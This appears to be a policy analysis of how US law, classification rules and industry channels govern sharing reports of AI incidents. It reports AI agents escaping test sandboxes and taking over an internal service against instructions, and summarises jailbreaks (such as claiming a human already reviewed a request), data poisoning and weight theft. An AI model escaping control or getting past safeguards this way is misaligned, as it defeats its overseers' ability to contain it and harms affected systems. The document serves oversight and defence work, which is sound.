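An AI agent's escape from a sandbox could qualify too, even if it harms nobody outside the company. A sandbox can be a security control, and the act defines a vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help someone defeat such a control. A developer could share the flaw that let its agents escape without settling whether it had "authorised" their behaviour. It could also share a flaw that an engineer fixed before any agent used it, so the act covers some near-misses that the mandatory rules leave out.

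The act offers less protection for the other information investigators would want, including the agent's instructions, how its training might have encouraged the behaviour, and why staff dismissed an earlier warning. Some of this might be necessary to describe the threat, but much of it is about the developer's judgement. An agent that sends a false police tip through a public web form probably falls outside the act altogether, because it hasn't defeated any security control.

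The act's coverage of jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safeguards, is less clear. The act covers methods of defeating a "security control", which it defines as a control that protects an information system or its information. A safeguard that stops a model from helping hackers arguably fits this definition because it protects the systems they would attack, but a safeguard against helping someone make a biological weapon doesn't. The same jailbreak might defeat both safeguards, and a developer would have a much better claim to protection if it shared the jailbreak as a hacking problem.

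If a test shows that a model can find serious flaws in industrial equipment, the developer can share those flaws under the act as vulnerabilities. The test score alone probably isn't an indicator, because it measures what the model could do and doesn't describe a particular threat. A high score on a test of biological weapons knowledge is clearly outside the act.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement among leading developers to share three kinds of information: threats to models, such as attackers' methods of gaining access; weaknesses, such as jailbreaks; and dangerous capabilities. The act clearly covers information about threats, but it covers only some information about weaknesses and leaves out most information about dangerous capabilities.

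It is less clear whether legal protections cover sharing information about attacks specific to AI. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden backdoors in models, warns that existing antitrust protections don't necessarily cover sharing about data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material used to train a model. The warning may be too cautious when the attacker breaks into a developer's training data, since that plainly harms the integrity of information on a system. It is more persuasive when the attacker publishes misleading text and waits for developers to collect it.

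Distillation raises a similar problem because it uses ordinary queries and involves no break-in. Daniel told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but that the statute would "absolutely" benefit from an update to address distillation.

### Conversations and customer records

When a customer misuses a model, the best evidence is often what the customer typed. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what companies that offer communications or remote computing services to the public may reveal voluntarily. With some exceptions, they may not give anyone the contents of customers' communications or give the government customer records, such as names, payment details and login addresses. They may give those records to private parties.

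Congress wrote the law before the web existed, and how far it protects a conversation with an AI model is unsettled. It clearly covers an email from one person to another. A prompt goes to the provider's own software, so a developer might argue that the rules for email don't apply. The law also protects data that customers send for remote processing, but that protection may not apply if the terms let the provider read the data for unrelated purposes, such as training future models. A cautious lawyer would assume that the law protects prompts until a court decides otherwise. The law protects foreign users too. A federal appeals court held in 2011 that it covered a foreign citizen's emails held by a US provider.

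The emergency exception is the most useful one here. A provider may give the government content and records if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The material must relate to the emergency. The exception would cover hackers who were about to shut down a hospital's power, but not hackers stealing a company's sales figures.

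Another exception lets a provider disclose what is necessary to protect its own rights or property. It might apply to fraudulent accounts or an attack on the developer, but it is a weaker basis for disclosures meant to protect someone else. A customer can also consent to disclosure, although a court might not accept a vague sentence in the terms of service as consent.

If no exception applies, investigators can use a subpoena to get basic account details but usually need a warrant for content. The developer can help by telling the FBI in general terms that it has evidence of a crime and keeping the data until the warrant arrives.

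The Stored Communications Act is seldom a problem in a control incident, because an agent under test usually has no customer. A developer can give the government its own agent's logs without revealing anyone's private conversation, once it has removed any data the agent took from others. The developer's concern is then how the government, or someone suing the company, might use the logs.

### Protections for confidential reports

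Companies have other ways to keep a report confidential, and these don't depend on renewal of the 2015 act.

A 2002 law protects "critical infrastructure information" that a company voluntarily submits to the Department of Homeland Security with a written request for protection. The department must keep it out of public records. If the company submitted the information in good faith, neither the government nor a private plaintiff may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. Officials can still use it in criminal investigations and give it to Congress.

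To be protected, the information must not normally be public and must relate to the security of critical infrastructure, which can include attacks, security tests and operational problems. A developer's warning about a power company easily qualifies. A report about the developer's own sandbox qualifies only if the sandbox is part of the country's critical infrastructure, which would be hard to show for an isolated test system. Under the U.S. Code, Homeland Security is the only department covered, so a developer that wants this protection should report there before going to CAISI, the FBI or the White House.

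The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. Violators can lose their jobs and spend up to a year in prison. This deters leaks, but it doesn't stop agencies from sharing a report with one another where other laws allow it. The company can't sue for damages under the Act, though it can ask a court to block an unlawful release.

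The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request federal records, but an incident report could fall under several of its exemptions. The most relevant cover classified information, records that another statute protects, confidential commercial information, and law enforcement records whose release would cause certain harms. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when a company customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. A developer that sends test results to CAISI should therefore ask for a written assurance of confidentiality first, and can't expect protection for scores it has already published.

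### A worked example

Suppose that on Monday 7 December 2026 a developer discovers that a foreign group is using its model to attack a US water utility. The group opened accounts under false names and got past a safeguard by claiming that the utility had hired it to do a security test. The model has written malware for the group and found two flaws in the utility's control equipment.

The table shows what the developer could do with each piece of evidence while the 2015 act is in force.

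| Evidence | Does the 2015 act cover it? | Other laws that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses of the attackers' servers | Yes | The Stored Communications Act may protect login addresses, but the 2015 act overrides it for indicators |
| Malware that the model wrote | Yes | It may count as user content; the 2015 act overrides that too |
| Prompts that directed the attack | Yes, where they are necessary to describe the method | The Stored Communications Act may protect the rest, except in an emergency |
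| Names and payment details on the accounts | Arguable | The Stored Communications Act bars voluntary disclosure to the government, with exceptions |
| Complete logs of the group's sessions | Only the relevant extracts | Investigators would usually need a warrant for the rest, except in an emergency |
| Flaws in the utility's equipment | Yes | The 2002 law on critical infrastructure information also fits |
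| An explanation of how the safeguard failed | Probably, because the safeguard was there to prevent hacking | The Trade Secrets Act and public records exemptions can protect the developer's confidential methods |
| The model's scores on internal hacking tests | Probably not | No general law bars sharing; public records exemptions may keep unpublished scores confidential |

The developer could send the server addresses, malware and equipment flaws through the Homeland Security portal that day. It could also send them to the utility, since the act permits sharing with private organisations. That might be the most urgent step, because the utility can disconnect its equipment while the agencies are still reading the report.

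The account details are difficult to classify because a name is not obviously a method of attack or a vulnerability. It may qualify only as "any other attribute" of the threat, but that category excludes information that another law prohibits a company from disclosing, and the Stored Communications Act normally prohibits giving customer records to the government. The developer could argue that the false identities were part of the group's method, but it would be safer to rely on the emergency exception or wait for the FBI to get a subpoena.

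Whether the emergency exception applies depends on how far the attack has gone. If the group can already change the chemicals in the drinking water, the developer can reasonably believe that lives are in danger and hand over the accounts and relevant conversations at once. If the group is still looking around the billing system, that belief is harder to justify. The developer doesn't have to be right about the danger, but its belief must be in good faith, and it should record its reasons.

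The failed safeguard and the test scores belong to the developer, so customer privacy does not prevent sharing them. CAISSI's experts could use both to judge whether other models have the same weakness. The developer might want to send the technical explanation through the portal and give CAISSI the scores separately, under a promise of confidentiality. It should leave opinions about blame out of both.

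If Congress let the act expire on Friday, the developer could continue to send the equipment flaws and its own test results. It would have to reconsider sending the prompts and any customer records it hadn't yet shared, because the Stored Communications Act would apply in full. If the water supply was in danger, the emergency exception would cover most of this material. In an ordinary espionage case, the FBI might have to wait for legal process.

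### What a company still risks

The 2015 act blocks lawsuits over sharing information, but none of these laws protects a developer from liability for the incident itself. If a developer's agent damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital could still sue over the damage, even if the developer had reported it quickly.

A plaintiff may not need the report, because lawyers can demand the company's underlying logs, emails and staff testimony. Sending the government a copy of a document doesn't make the original secret. The 2002 law blocks direct use of a protected submission in a civil case, but it doesn't block using the same facts obtained from another source.

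If lawyers helped prepare a candid internal analysis, the company may be able to keep it out of court as a privileged document. Sharing an indicator under the 2015 act preserves that privilege. However, most federal appeals courts have held that a company that voluntarily gives a privileged document to the government can no longer withhold it from opponents in court. A developer that gave CAISSI its lawyers' full account of an escape could therefore have to give it to the victims too.

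Prosecutors have even more freedom, because they can use indicators in computer fraud cases and nothing in the act exempts the company that supplied the indicators. The ban on regulatory use covers only "lawful" activities, so a state that accused a developer of breaking the law could argue that the ban didn't apply. California's lawsuit against OpenAI makes this a practical concern.

CIRCIA offers stronger protection. Reports to CISA, and documents that a company creates solely to prepare them, cannot be used as evidence or obtained by opposing lawyers through discovery. CIRCIA also restricts the use of reports for regulation. Victims can still use the company's ordinary records to prove their case. These protections extend to voluntary reports of cyber incidents, but it is less clear how far a company can rely on them before CISA's rule is final. Even under the final rule, an incident that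 involved no harm to a computer system would probably not qualify.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects people who meet certain conditions. Several proposals would create one for AI incidents, but they address different fears.

The first legal risk that companies fear is antitrust liability. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes an exemption for developers that share safety information in good faith, modelled on the one in the 2015 act. *AI Integrity* asks the Department of Homeland Security to create a safe harbour for information about attacks specific to AI. The department could issue guidance, but only Congress could change antitrust law. These proposals would mainly help developers share information with one another, because a company that reports its own incident to the FBI has little reason to worry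 about antitrust law.

Updating the definitions in the 2015 act would help more with reports to the government. Daniel suggested a medium-term renewal of the existing act, which would give Congress time to add the types of information AI companies need to share. New definitions could cover distillation, all safeguard bypasses and control incidents that involve no hacking. They would also widen the range of customer data that companies could share without a warrant, so Congress would need to decide how much of a conversation is necessary to describe a threat.

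Companies are unlikely to volunteer their mistakes to an agency that can fine them. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed reporting systems in nine industries and found that few try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible. They suggest that the two purposes may need separate systems.

In aviation, pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. The Federal Aviation Administration waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days, but the arrangement excludes accidents and crimes. CAISI might fill NASA's role for AI because it has technical expertise and no power to fine developers. However, its close ties to the White House could make companies doubt that a report would stay within the agency.

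The Frontier Model Forum argues that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It also warns that companies will share less if joining a voluntary exchange can trigger a duty to report. The Forum is not neutral, since its members would benefit from stronger protection, but experts with a wider range of interests also consider sharing important. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society ranked better information and incident sharing second in importance among measures to improve AI security. The paper calls for channels that companies can use "without competitive or legal concerns".

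The recent incidents only modestly support the idea that legal fear is the main obstacle to sharing. A safe harbour would not have helped OpenAI find the Medicare breach sooner, and its executives had a different reason for not reporting the 2023 intrusion to the FBI. Legal caution may better explain what companies leave out of their reports, but outsiders can't easily see those omissions.

There is a strong case for protecting a company's report while leaving the company liable for the conduct it describes. Immunity for anything a developer disclosed would leave victims to bear the losses from its mistakes, and would reward a company for reporting damage it could have prevented. A rule like CIRCIA's would avoid both problems, and Congress could extend it to control incidents and serious near-misses. Congress could also limit the protection to companies that report within a few days of discovery,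 which would give developers worried about lawsuits a reason to report sooner.

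## What do industry and joint public-private channels add?

Industry and joint public-private channels let companies warn one another about an attack or a flaw within hours, without first deciding whether it meets a legal definition. Developers run some of these channels themselves and share others with federal agencies. The channels work best for technical findings. They are less reliable for informing CISA, the FBI or the NSA of a developer's incident, because the channels' published terms do not require developers to report incidents.

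### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit organisation with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with one another. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page gives examples of the three kinds of information it covers:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks, poisoned training data and other ways of getting around a model's safeguards.
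- **Threats**, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model. Members can share who the attackers may be, how they get in and what technical traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as skill at hacking, at developing weapons of mass destruction or at acting autonomously.

Theft of model weights clearly belongs under threats. Misuse fits only in part. If hackers used a member's model to attack a hospital, the trick that got them past the model's safeguards would count as a vulnerability. But the agreement less clearly covers the hackers' servers or their other targets, because the attack is aimed at a hospital rather than a model. Control incidents have no category of their own, but a developer could present an agent's escape as a weakness in the model or as a sign of worrying autonomy, and the other members would probably accept either.

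The Forum has published little about how a report moves from one company to another. It says it has built legal and technical systems for confidential exchange that protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it does not say whether all six companies receive every report, or how quickly. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a Forum progress update from February 2026, lists security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols among the things members had shared. In a brief that May, the Forum credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. It gave no figures or examples, so outsiders cannot judge how much the companies share or whether they report their own failures.

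A company that receives information may use it only for certain purposes. The brief lists nine, including detecting threats, testing models and preparing for incidents, but telling a government agency is not among them. Suppose Anthropic warned Google that a foreign group was trying to steal model weights. Anthropic could tell the FBI, since the information is its own. Google might need Anthropic's permission to do the same, unless the agreement's full text allows more than the brief's summary does.

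No government agency is a party to the agreement. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum was still planning to "explore appropriate information sharing with government partners", and it told a NIST workshop that month that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. If OpenAI told the other members about a break-in, federal agencies would not hear of it unless one of the companies chose to tell them.

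### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum's May brief argues that people often confuse three activities. The table applies the brief's distinctions to the agents' takeover of OpenAI's Artifactory service.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After a defined event, by a deadline | As soon as someone identifies the incident |
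| Who tells whom | Companies, researchers and governments tell one another | A company tells an authority | Depends on the incident |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Official awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| In the Artifactory case | Warning other developers how the agents got out | Telling an agency that agents had taken over the service | Taking the service offline and fixing the flaw |

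The Forum thinks voluntary sharing is generally better suited to near-misses and minor incidents, so that trivial reports do not bury serious ones. But the Forum's own channel has no government members, so CISA would not receive a near-miss reported only there. Under this approach, OpenAI might have told only its competitors about the Artifactory takeover.

The brief also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have found the root cause by then. CISA already largely avoids this problem by taking a first report immediately and updates later.

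### CISA's AI playbook

In January 2025 the AI group of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's forum with companies, published a playbook for sharing information about threats to AI systems. Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the contributors. Much of the content came from two exercises in 2024. Microsoft hosted the first, and the data company Scale AI hosted the second, which simulated an AI security incident in the financial sector.

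The playbook contains two checklists. The one for attacks in progress covers what happened, how the company detected it, which AI systems it affected and what technical traces the attackers left. The one for vulnerabilities includes the affected product, how the flaw works and what an attacker could do with it.

CISA's analysts check what they receive, combine it with other information and decide who needs it. Recipients can include other agencies, companies in the collaborative and foreign partners. The sender can limit further sharing by marking the information under the Traffic Light Protocol, a convention that security teams use worldwide. Red restricts it to the people who receive it directly, amber to people who need to know within the recipients' organisations and their clients, and green to the wider security community. Information marked "clear" can go to anyone.

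The playbook deals with attackers, so it suits theft and hijacked agents better than agents that misbehave on their own. Sharing is voluntary and depends on companies trusting the officials who receive their information. Eric Wenger of Cisco, which contributed to the playbook, told Axios that the exercises let companies look officials "in the eye" and see that they would use the information as the companies expected.

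Many of those relationships may not have survived. CISA's director and other senior officials left in January 2025, within a week of the playbook's publication. By May 2026, CISA was short of staff and money. A source in *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (Axios, 2026) said CISA employees no longer seemed empowered to work with industry as they used to. It is unclear how much of the collaborative still operates.

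*As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that the administration had left CISA out of public discussion of the Super Intelligence Force, which might have given the agency a new role. Experts thought this could hamper the force's work with critical infrastructure companies. CISA helped write the October guidance on control incidents, so it is still involved in the subject. A developer that plans to rely on the 2025 playbook should nevertheless check now, before an incident, that its contacts still work.

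CISA has also rebuilt the councils in which infrastructure companies meet officials, as Edwards (2026) reported in July in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the new framework lacks the liability protections that had encouraged executives to discuss incidents candidly under the old one.

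### An information-sharing centre for AI

Many industries have an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC. Banks and other financial companies set theirs up in 1999 and pay for it through membership fees. If a bank finds new malware on its network, its security staff can send the centre a sample and the addresses of the servers that control it, without revealing the bank's name to other members. The centre's analysts check the submission, add anything other members have seen and send out an alert so other banks can block the same servers. The centre also exchanges warnings with the Treasury and CISA. The centre cannot punish members, and telling it about an attack does not satisfy a bank's duty to tell its regulators.

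In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that there was no timeline for creating it. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a draft memo on how to create the centre was still circulating among agencies. Andersen said the government wanted to get the design right so that industry would not feel the need for "a separate, parallel group" later. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the centre has opened.

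One criticism of the idea is that it would serve the wrong companies. The plan's stated aim was to share threat information "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", which suggests a service for the power companies, hospitals and banks that use AI. Those companies mainly need to know when a model they rely on has a flaw, whereas a frontier developer whose model weights have been stolen needs to contact agencies that can look for the thieves, and to learn what those agencies already know. *AI Integrity* therefore proposes a version in which frontier developers and national security agencies exchange threat intelligence.

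One centre could try to do both jobs. Cybersecurity Dive expected the AI-ISAC to let AI companies compare threats and brief the government, which could then alert infrastructure operators. But a developer would probably say less about its own mistakes to hundreds of its customers than to five competitors and a few cleared officials, so a combined centre would need a smaller group within it for sensitive cases.

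Others doubt that AI needs a new centre. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, published by the technology industry's own ISAC (IT-ISAC), argues for using the existing ones. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director similarly told a House subcommittee in June that building on trusted relationships would be "faster and more effective" than creating institutions from scratch. Both organisations run channels that a new centre might compete with, but the slow progress since 2025 supports their argument about speed.

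Companies can start a centre without the government's help. Eight communications companies, including AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, jointly set up a non-profit ISAC in May 2026 (McCann, 2026, *US Comms Giants Unite for New Cyber Initiative*). The Forum already gives AI developers something similar, but it lacks an established link to the government. That link is the most useful thing the AI-ISAC could add.

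A more ambitious proposal is to designate AI as its own critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covered a report in August that recommended this. The designation would give developers a clear federal counterpart and access to more government services, though CISA would need the staff to provide them.

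### Gold Eagle

The government has moved much faster on software flaws. On 14 July 2026 it launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that AI systems discover. An executive order in June had called for it, according to Inside Privacy. The Treasury manages it, and CISA, the Defense Department and others contribute. CyberScoop reported that it was already receiving information when it launched.

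Gold Eagle brings AI developers together with companies that provide essential services. Insurance Journal reported in *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, did not specify which developers were involved. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had oversold the programme, but that the programme could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first.

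The clearinghouse collects flaws, not accounts of incidents. If an AI developer's agents escaped through a new flaw in a product like Artifactory today, the developer could report the flaw to Gold Eagle so that the product's other users could protect themselves. But it could leave out that its own agents had found the flaw and used it against instructions, so the Treasury would not learn the more alarming part of what happened.

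### Testing agreements with CAISSI

Several developers already have a regular relationship with government experts through CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the centre test their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements and had recently renegotiated them. SecureWorld describes these five as all the major US frontier developers, but its list omits Meta and Amazon.

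By then the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. Developers sometimes supply a version with weaker safeguards so that the testers can see what the model can do. The centre has also found weaknesses that companies could fix. For example, people could get past an Anthropic model's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, and Anthropic corrected the problem.

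Public descriptions of the agreements cover testing and research but do not mention incidents. The full texts, which do not appear to be public, may include a promise to notify the centre of incidents. If OpenAI had made such a promise, it had no visible effect in the Hugging Face case, where the official known to have received a briefing was the president's science adviser.

The agreements could still help after an incident. A developer's safety staff will know whom to call at CAISI, and CAISI's testers may already know the model. The testers also have contacts elsewhere in government through a task force on testing AI for national security risks. According to NIST, the task force had participants from more than 10 agencies in May 2026. It exists to evaluate models, but someone who meets NSA or CISA colleagues there will find it easier to pass on an urgent warning.

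Adding incidents to the agreements would be simple in principle and would require no new law. Each developer could agree to report to CAISI any serious control incident involving a model that the centre has tested or is about to test. However, SecureWorld points out that the centre has no permanent legal standing, and that the White House forced out a new director after four days because of ties to Anthropic. A developer on bad terms with the administration might hesitate to confide in the centre.

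### Can voluntary channels be enough?

The best argument for these channels is that they can work before it is settled what the law should require. The breakouts at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta suggest that the companies shared a problem. If OpenAI had told the other Forum members in late May how its agents were reaching the internet, those companies could have checked their own test environments several weeks earlier. A report to a state office probably would not have reached their engineers as quickly.

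Members of small, closed groups also find it easier to be candid because they know who will read what they write, but everyone outside the group misses the warning. Neither xAI, which has a testing agreement with the government, nor Hugging Face, which most needed a warning in July, belongs to the Forum. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. This would help xAI more than future victims that don't develop frontier models.

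The lack of a duty to report matters most when a company is at fault, because it has less to gain from reporting its own failure than from reporting someone else's crime. Companies will therefore tend to report theft attempts and misuse through voluntary channels more than control incidents. Because the exchanges are confidential, Congress cannot check whether this is happening, or whether the companies share enough to make a reporting law less urgent.

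Expert opinion supports investing in these channels, with some reservations about cost. The specialists Gekker and colleagues consulted scored information and incident sharing high for importance but ranked it only sixth for cost-effectiveness, behind response playbooks, which ranked third. Updating CISA's playbook to cover control incidents and staffing the contact points it relies on would be an inexpensive first step.

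The Forum's members could also agree that any company that suffers a theft of weights or a serious control incident will tell the other members and, within a day or two, CISA or the FBI. The Forum is concerned about sharing that triggers a duty to report. That is a good reason to leave jailbreaks and near-misses out of the agreement, but a weaker reason to leave out theft, because the largest developers will very probably have to report theft anyway once CIRCIA takes effect.

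## What happens when incident information becomes classified?

A developer's own incident report is normally unclassified, however it reaches the federal government, but information that agencies add to it may be classified. If the NSA links a theft of model weights to a foreign spy service, the developer may learn only part of what the government knows, and most of its engineers could not legally read the rest.

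### Who may classify, and what

President Obama set the current rules in 2009, and a later president can replace them without Congress. Under the National Archives' *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an official may classify information only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The official has "original classification authority". The president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials chosen by the president have it, and some of them can delegate it in writing.
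2. The US government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
3. It belongs to one of eight categories. After an AI incident, the likeliest are intelligence sources and methods, information from foreign governments, technology relating to national security, weaknesses in important systems, and weapons of mass destruction.
4. The official can describe the damage to national security that an unauthorised disclosure could reasonably cause.

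Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure could cause "damage", Secret if it could cause "serious" damage, and Top Secret if it could cause "exceptionally grave" damage. An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify something must leave it unclassified.

The second condition keeps ordinary company reports unclassified. OpenAI's report on the agents' takeover of Artifactory described the company's own systems and drew on its own logs. Sending a copy to CISA would not normally have changed its status, because the order defines control as the originating agency's power to regulate access to information, and CISA would only have received the report. Similarly, Defense Department policy bars officials from classifying private research that reveals nothing classified unless the government acquires a proprietary interest in it. A developer can therefore usually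 publish its own account of a theft, though the FBI may ask it to wait.

An agency's own analysis can be classified because the government produces it. A CISA analyst who compares a developer's logs with NSA intercepts can produce a classified memo without original classification authority, because anyone who summarises classified material must carry its markings over to the new document.

An agency can classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something sensitive that none of them reveals alone. Suppose five developers each report a failed break-in from a different internet address. Each report is unclassified, but a government list showing that one foreign military unit used all five addresses could be classified Secret.

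When a developer works under a government contract, information about an incident can be classified from the start. For example, if the developer's agent misbehaved on a classified NSA network, the developer's first account of the incident might be classified because it described that network. Under Executive Order 13526, a contractor's employee who writes something new that seems to need classification must protect it and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

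### Private information that the government can still restrict

Two older laws can restrict information that the government neither owns nor produced.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers "restricted data", which includes information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons and producing the material for them. This information is restricted from the moment it exists unless the government has declassified it. The government interprets this to include information that a private citizen develops from public sources. In 1979 it relied on the act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so the higher courts never ruled on the law's scope.

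If a user jailbroke a model and obtained accurate details of a weapon design, the conversation might contain restricted data even though a private company's model wrote it. How the law applies to a model's output is untested. A careful developer would ask the Energy Department how to deliver the transcript before emailing it or uploading it to CISA's portal.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the Patent Office order an applicant to keep an invention secret if publishing it would harm national security, even if the inventor used only private money. An order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. Because the law applies to patent applications, it will rarely affect an incident report, but it could affect a developer that tried to patent a new defence after an attack.

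### The ban on hiding mistakes

Officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to restrain competition, or to prevent embarrassment to "a person, organization, or agency". For example, CISA could not classify a memo to hide that it had mislaid a developer's warning, and the FBI could not classify one to spare a developer bad publicity before a share sale.

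The ban's weakness is that it depends on the official's motive. If a memo revealed both that CISA had mislaid a warning and that the NSA was reading a foreign group's messages, an official could legitimately classify it to protect the NSA's work, which would also conceal CISA's mistake. Executive Order 13526 is meant to limit this by requiring agencies to mark which portions of a document are classified. Where practicable, they must also move small amounts of classified material to a separate addendum or prepare an unclassified version.

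People with authorised access who think a classification is improper can challenge it without retribution and appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. The developer described in the memo may not have that access. Outsiders can ask for a declassification review, but this is hard to do if they don't know the document exists. Congress also has doubts about how agencies use these powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* recounts that Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act less than a year after Obama's order.

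### One theft report, step by step

Suppose a developer finds that intruders have copied the weights of an unreleased model.

The developer's security team sends CISA a report containing the addresses of the servers that received the weights, a sample of the intruders' malware and the times of the transfers. It marks the report amber under the Traffic Light Protocol. The marking has no legal force, so the developer would also have to request protection under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002.

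CISA may treat its copy of a developer's incident report as controlled unclassified information. This label covers unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows agencies to protect, such as trade secrets. Readers need a lawful government purpose but no clearance, so CISA could show the report to an FBI agent or a state official. The label does not restrict the developer's original.

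CISA passes the report to the FBI and to ODNI's cyber centre. The report is unclassified, so it is easy to copy onto a classified network. NSA analysts search the agency's foreign intelligence for the server addresses. They might find that one server belongs to a foreign intelligence service whose messages the NSA is reading.

The agencies write a classified assessment of who took the model weights, how the NSA knows and what the thieves plan to do with the weights. The facts the developer reported remain unclassified, but the finding that a foreign spy service was behind the theft is probably Secret or Top Secret. If that service learned that the NSA had identified it, it could work out which of its servers the NSA was watching and abandon them.

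**The developer gets a reduced version of the classified report.** Intelligence analysts often write a "tear-line", a passage that keeps the useful conclusions and leaves out the sources. If the full report describes intercepted messages between named officers, the tear-line might contain only the conclusion that a state-sponsored group probably took the weights and a recommendation that the developer search its logs for three more addresses.

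| Version | Usual marking | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's report | Traffic Light Protocol amber | People at CISA and other recipients who need it |
| CISA's copy | Controlled unclassified information, if a law or policy protects it | People with a lawful government purpose |
| Joint assessment | Secret or Top Secret | Cleared people who need to know |
| Tear-line | Unclassified, often with limits on further sharing | The developer, and perhaps other likely targets |

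The developer has some basis for expecting an answer. A 2013 executive order directs agencies to produce timely unclassified reports when they learn of a cyber threat to a specific US target. The 2015 information-sharing act also requires them to have procedures for sharing classified threat indicators with cleared company staff and declassified ones with others, though that requirement will end if the act lapses.

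A tear-line gives a developer enough information to block a server. It is less useful for harder decisions, such as whether to suspend an employee or rebuild a network, because the developer cannot see why the agencies called a conclusion "probable".

Public advisories involve the same compromise. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA published one on distillation. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They judged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) since 2024 and that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. A developer can use the names to review suspicious accounts, but it would need to see the underlying intelligence to judge how strong the evidence of the government's awareness is.

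Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported in April that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had set out a plan to share intelligence on these campaigns with US AI companies. The advisory came about five months after the plan, though agencies may have briefed some companies privately in the meantime.

### Who can read the classified version?

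To read classified information, a person needs an official decision that they are eligible, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. Being the victim of the theft establishes only the need to know.

Company staff can't apply for a security clearance on their own. A federal agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor them, and the government then investigates their backgrounds. With rare exceptions, only US citizens qualify, which is a serious limit in an industry that recruits researchers worldwide.

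A company that wants to do classified work also needs a facility clearance. The government examines its ownership, including any foreign influence, and clears its senior managers. The company needs further approval to store classified papers on its premises. The most sensitive intelligence must stay in a specially secured room. A developer without such a room can send cleared staff to read a report at a government building.

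Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services for classified work, so they have cleared staff and facilities. A newer developer may have only a few cleared employees, and they may work on government sales instead of protecting model weights. Even a cleared head of security couldn't give uncleared engineers a classified list of servers to block. The engineers would have to wait for a tear-line, an unclassified version of the information.

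A classified briefing can also make it harder for the company to speak publicly. If its head of security already suspected a particular country and then heard the same from the NSA, a later statement naming that country might look like a leak. A dated record of what the company knew before the briefing would help show which conclusions were its own.

Clearances may become quicker to obtain. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency who described using AI to make very small decisions and then bring them to a person. But faster checks won't help on the day of a theft if nobody at the company is already in the clearance process. Developers should choose several people for clearance in advance, including someone who can order a network shut down.

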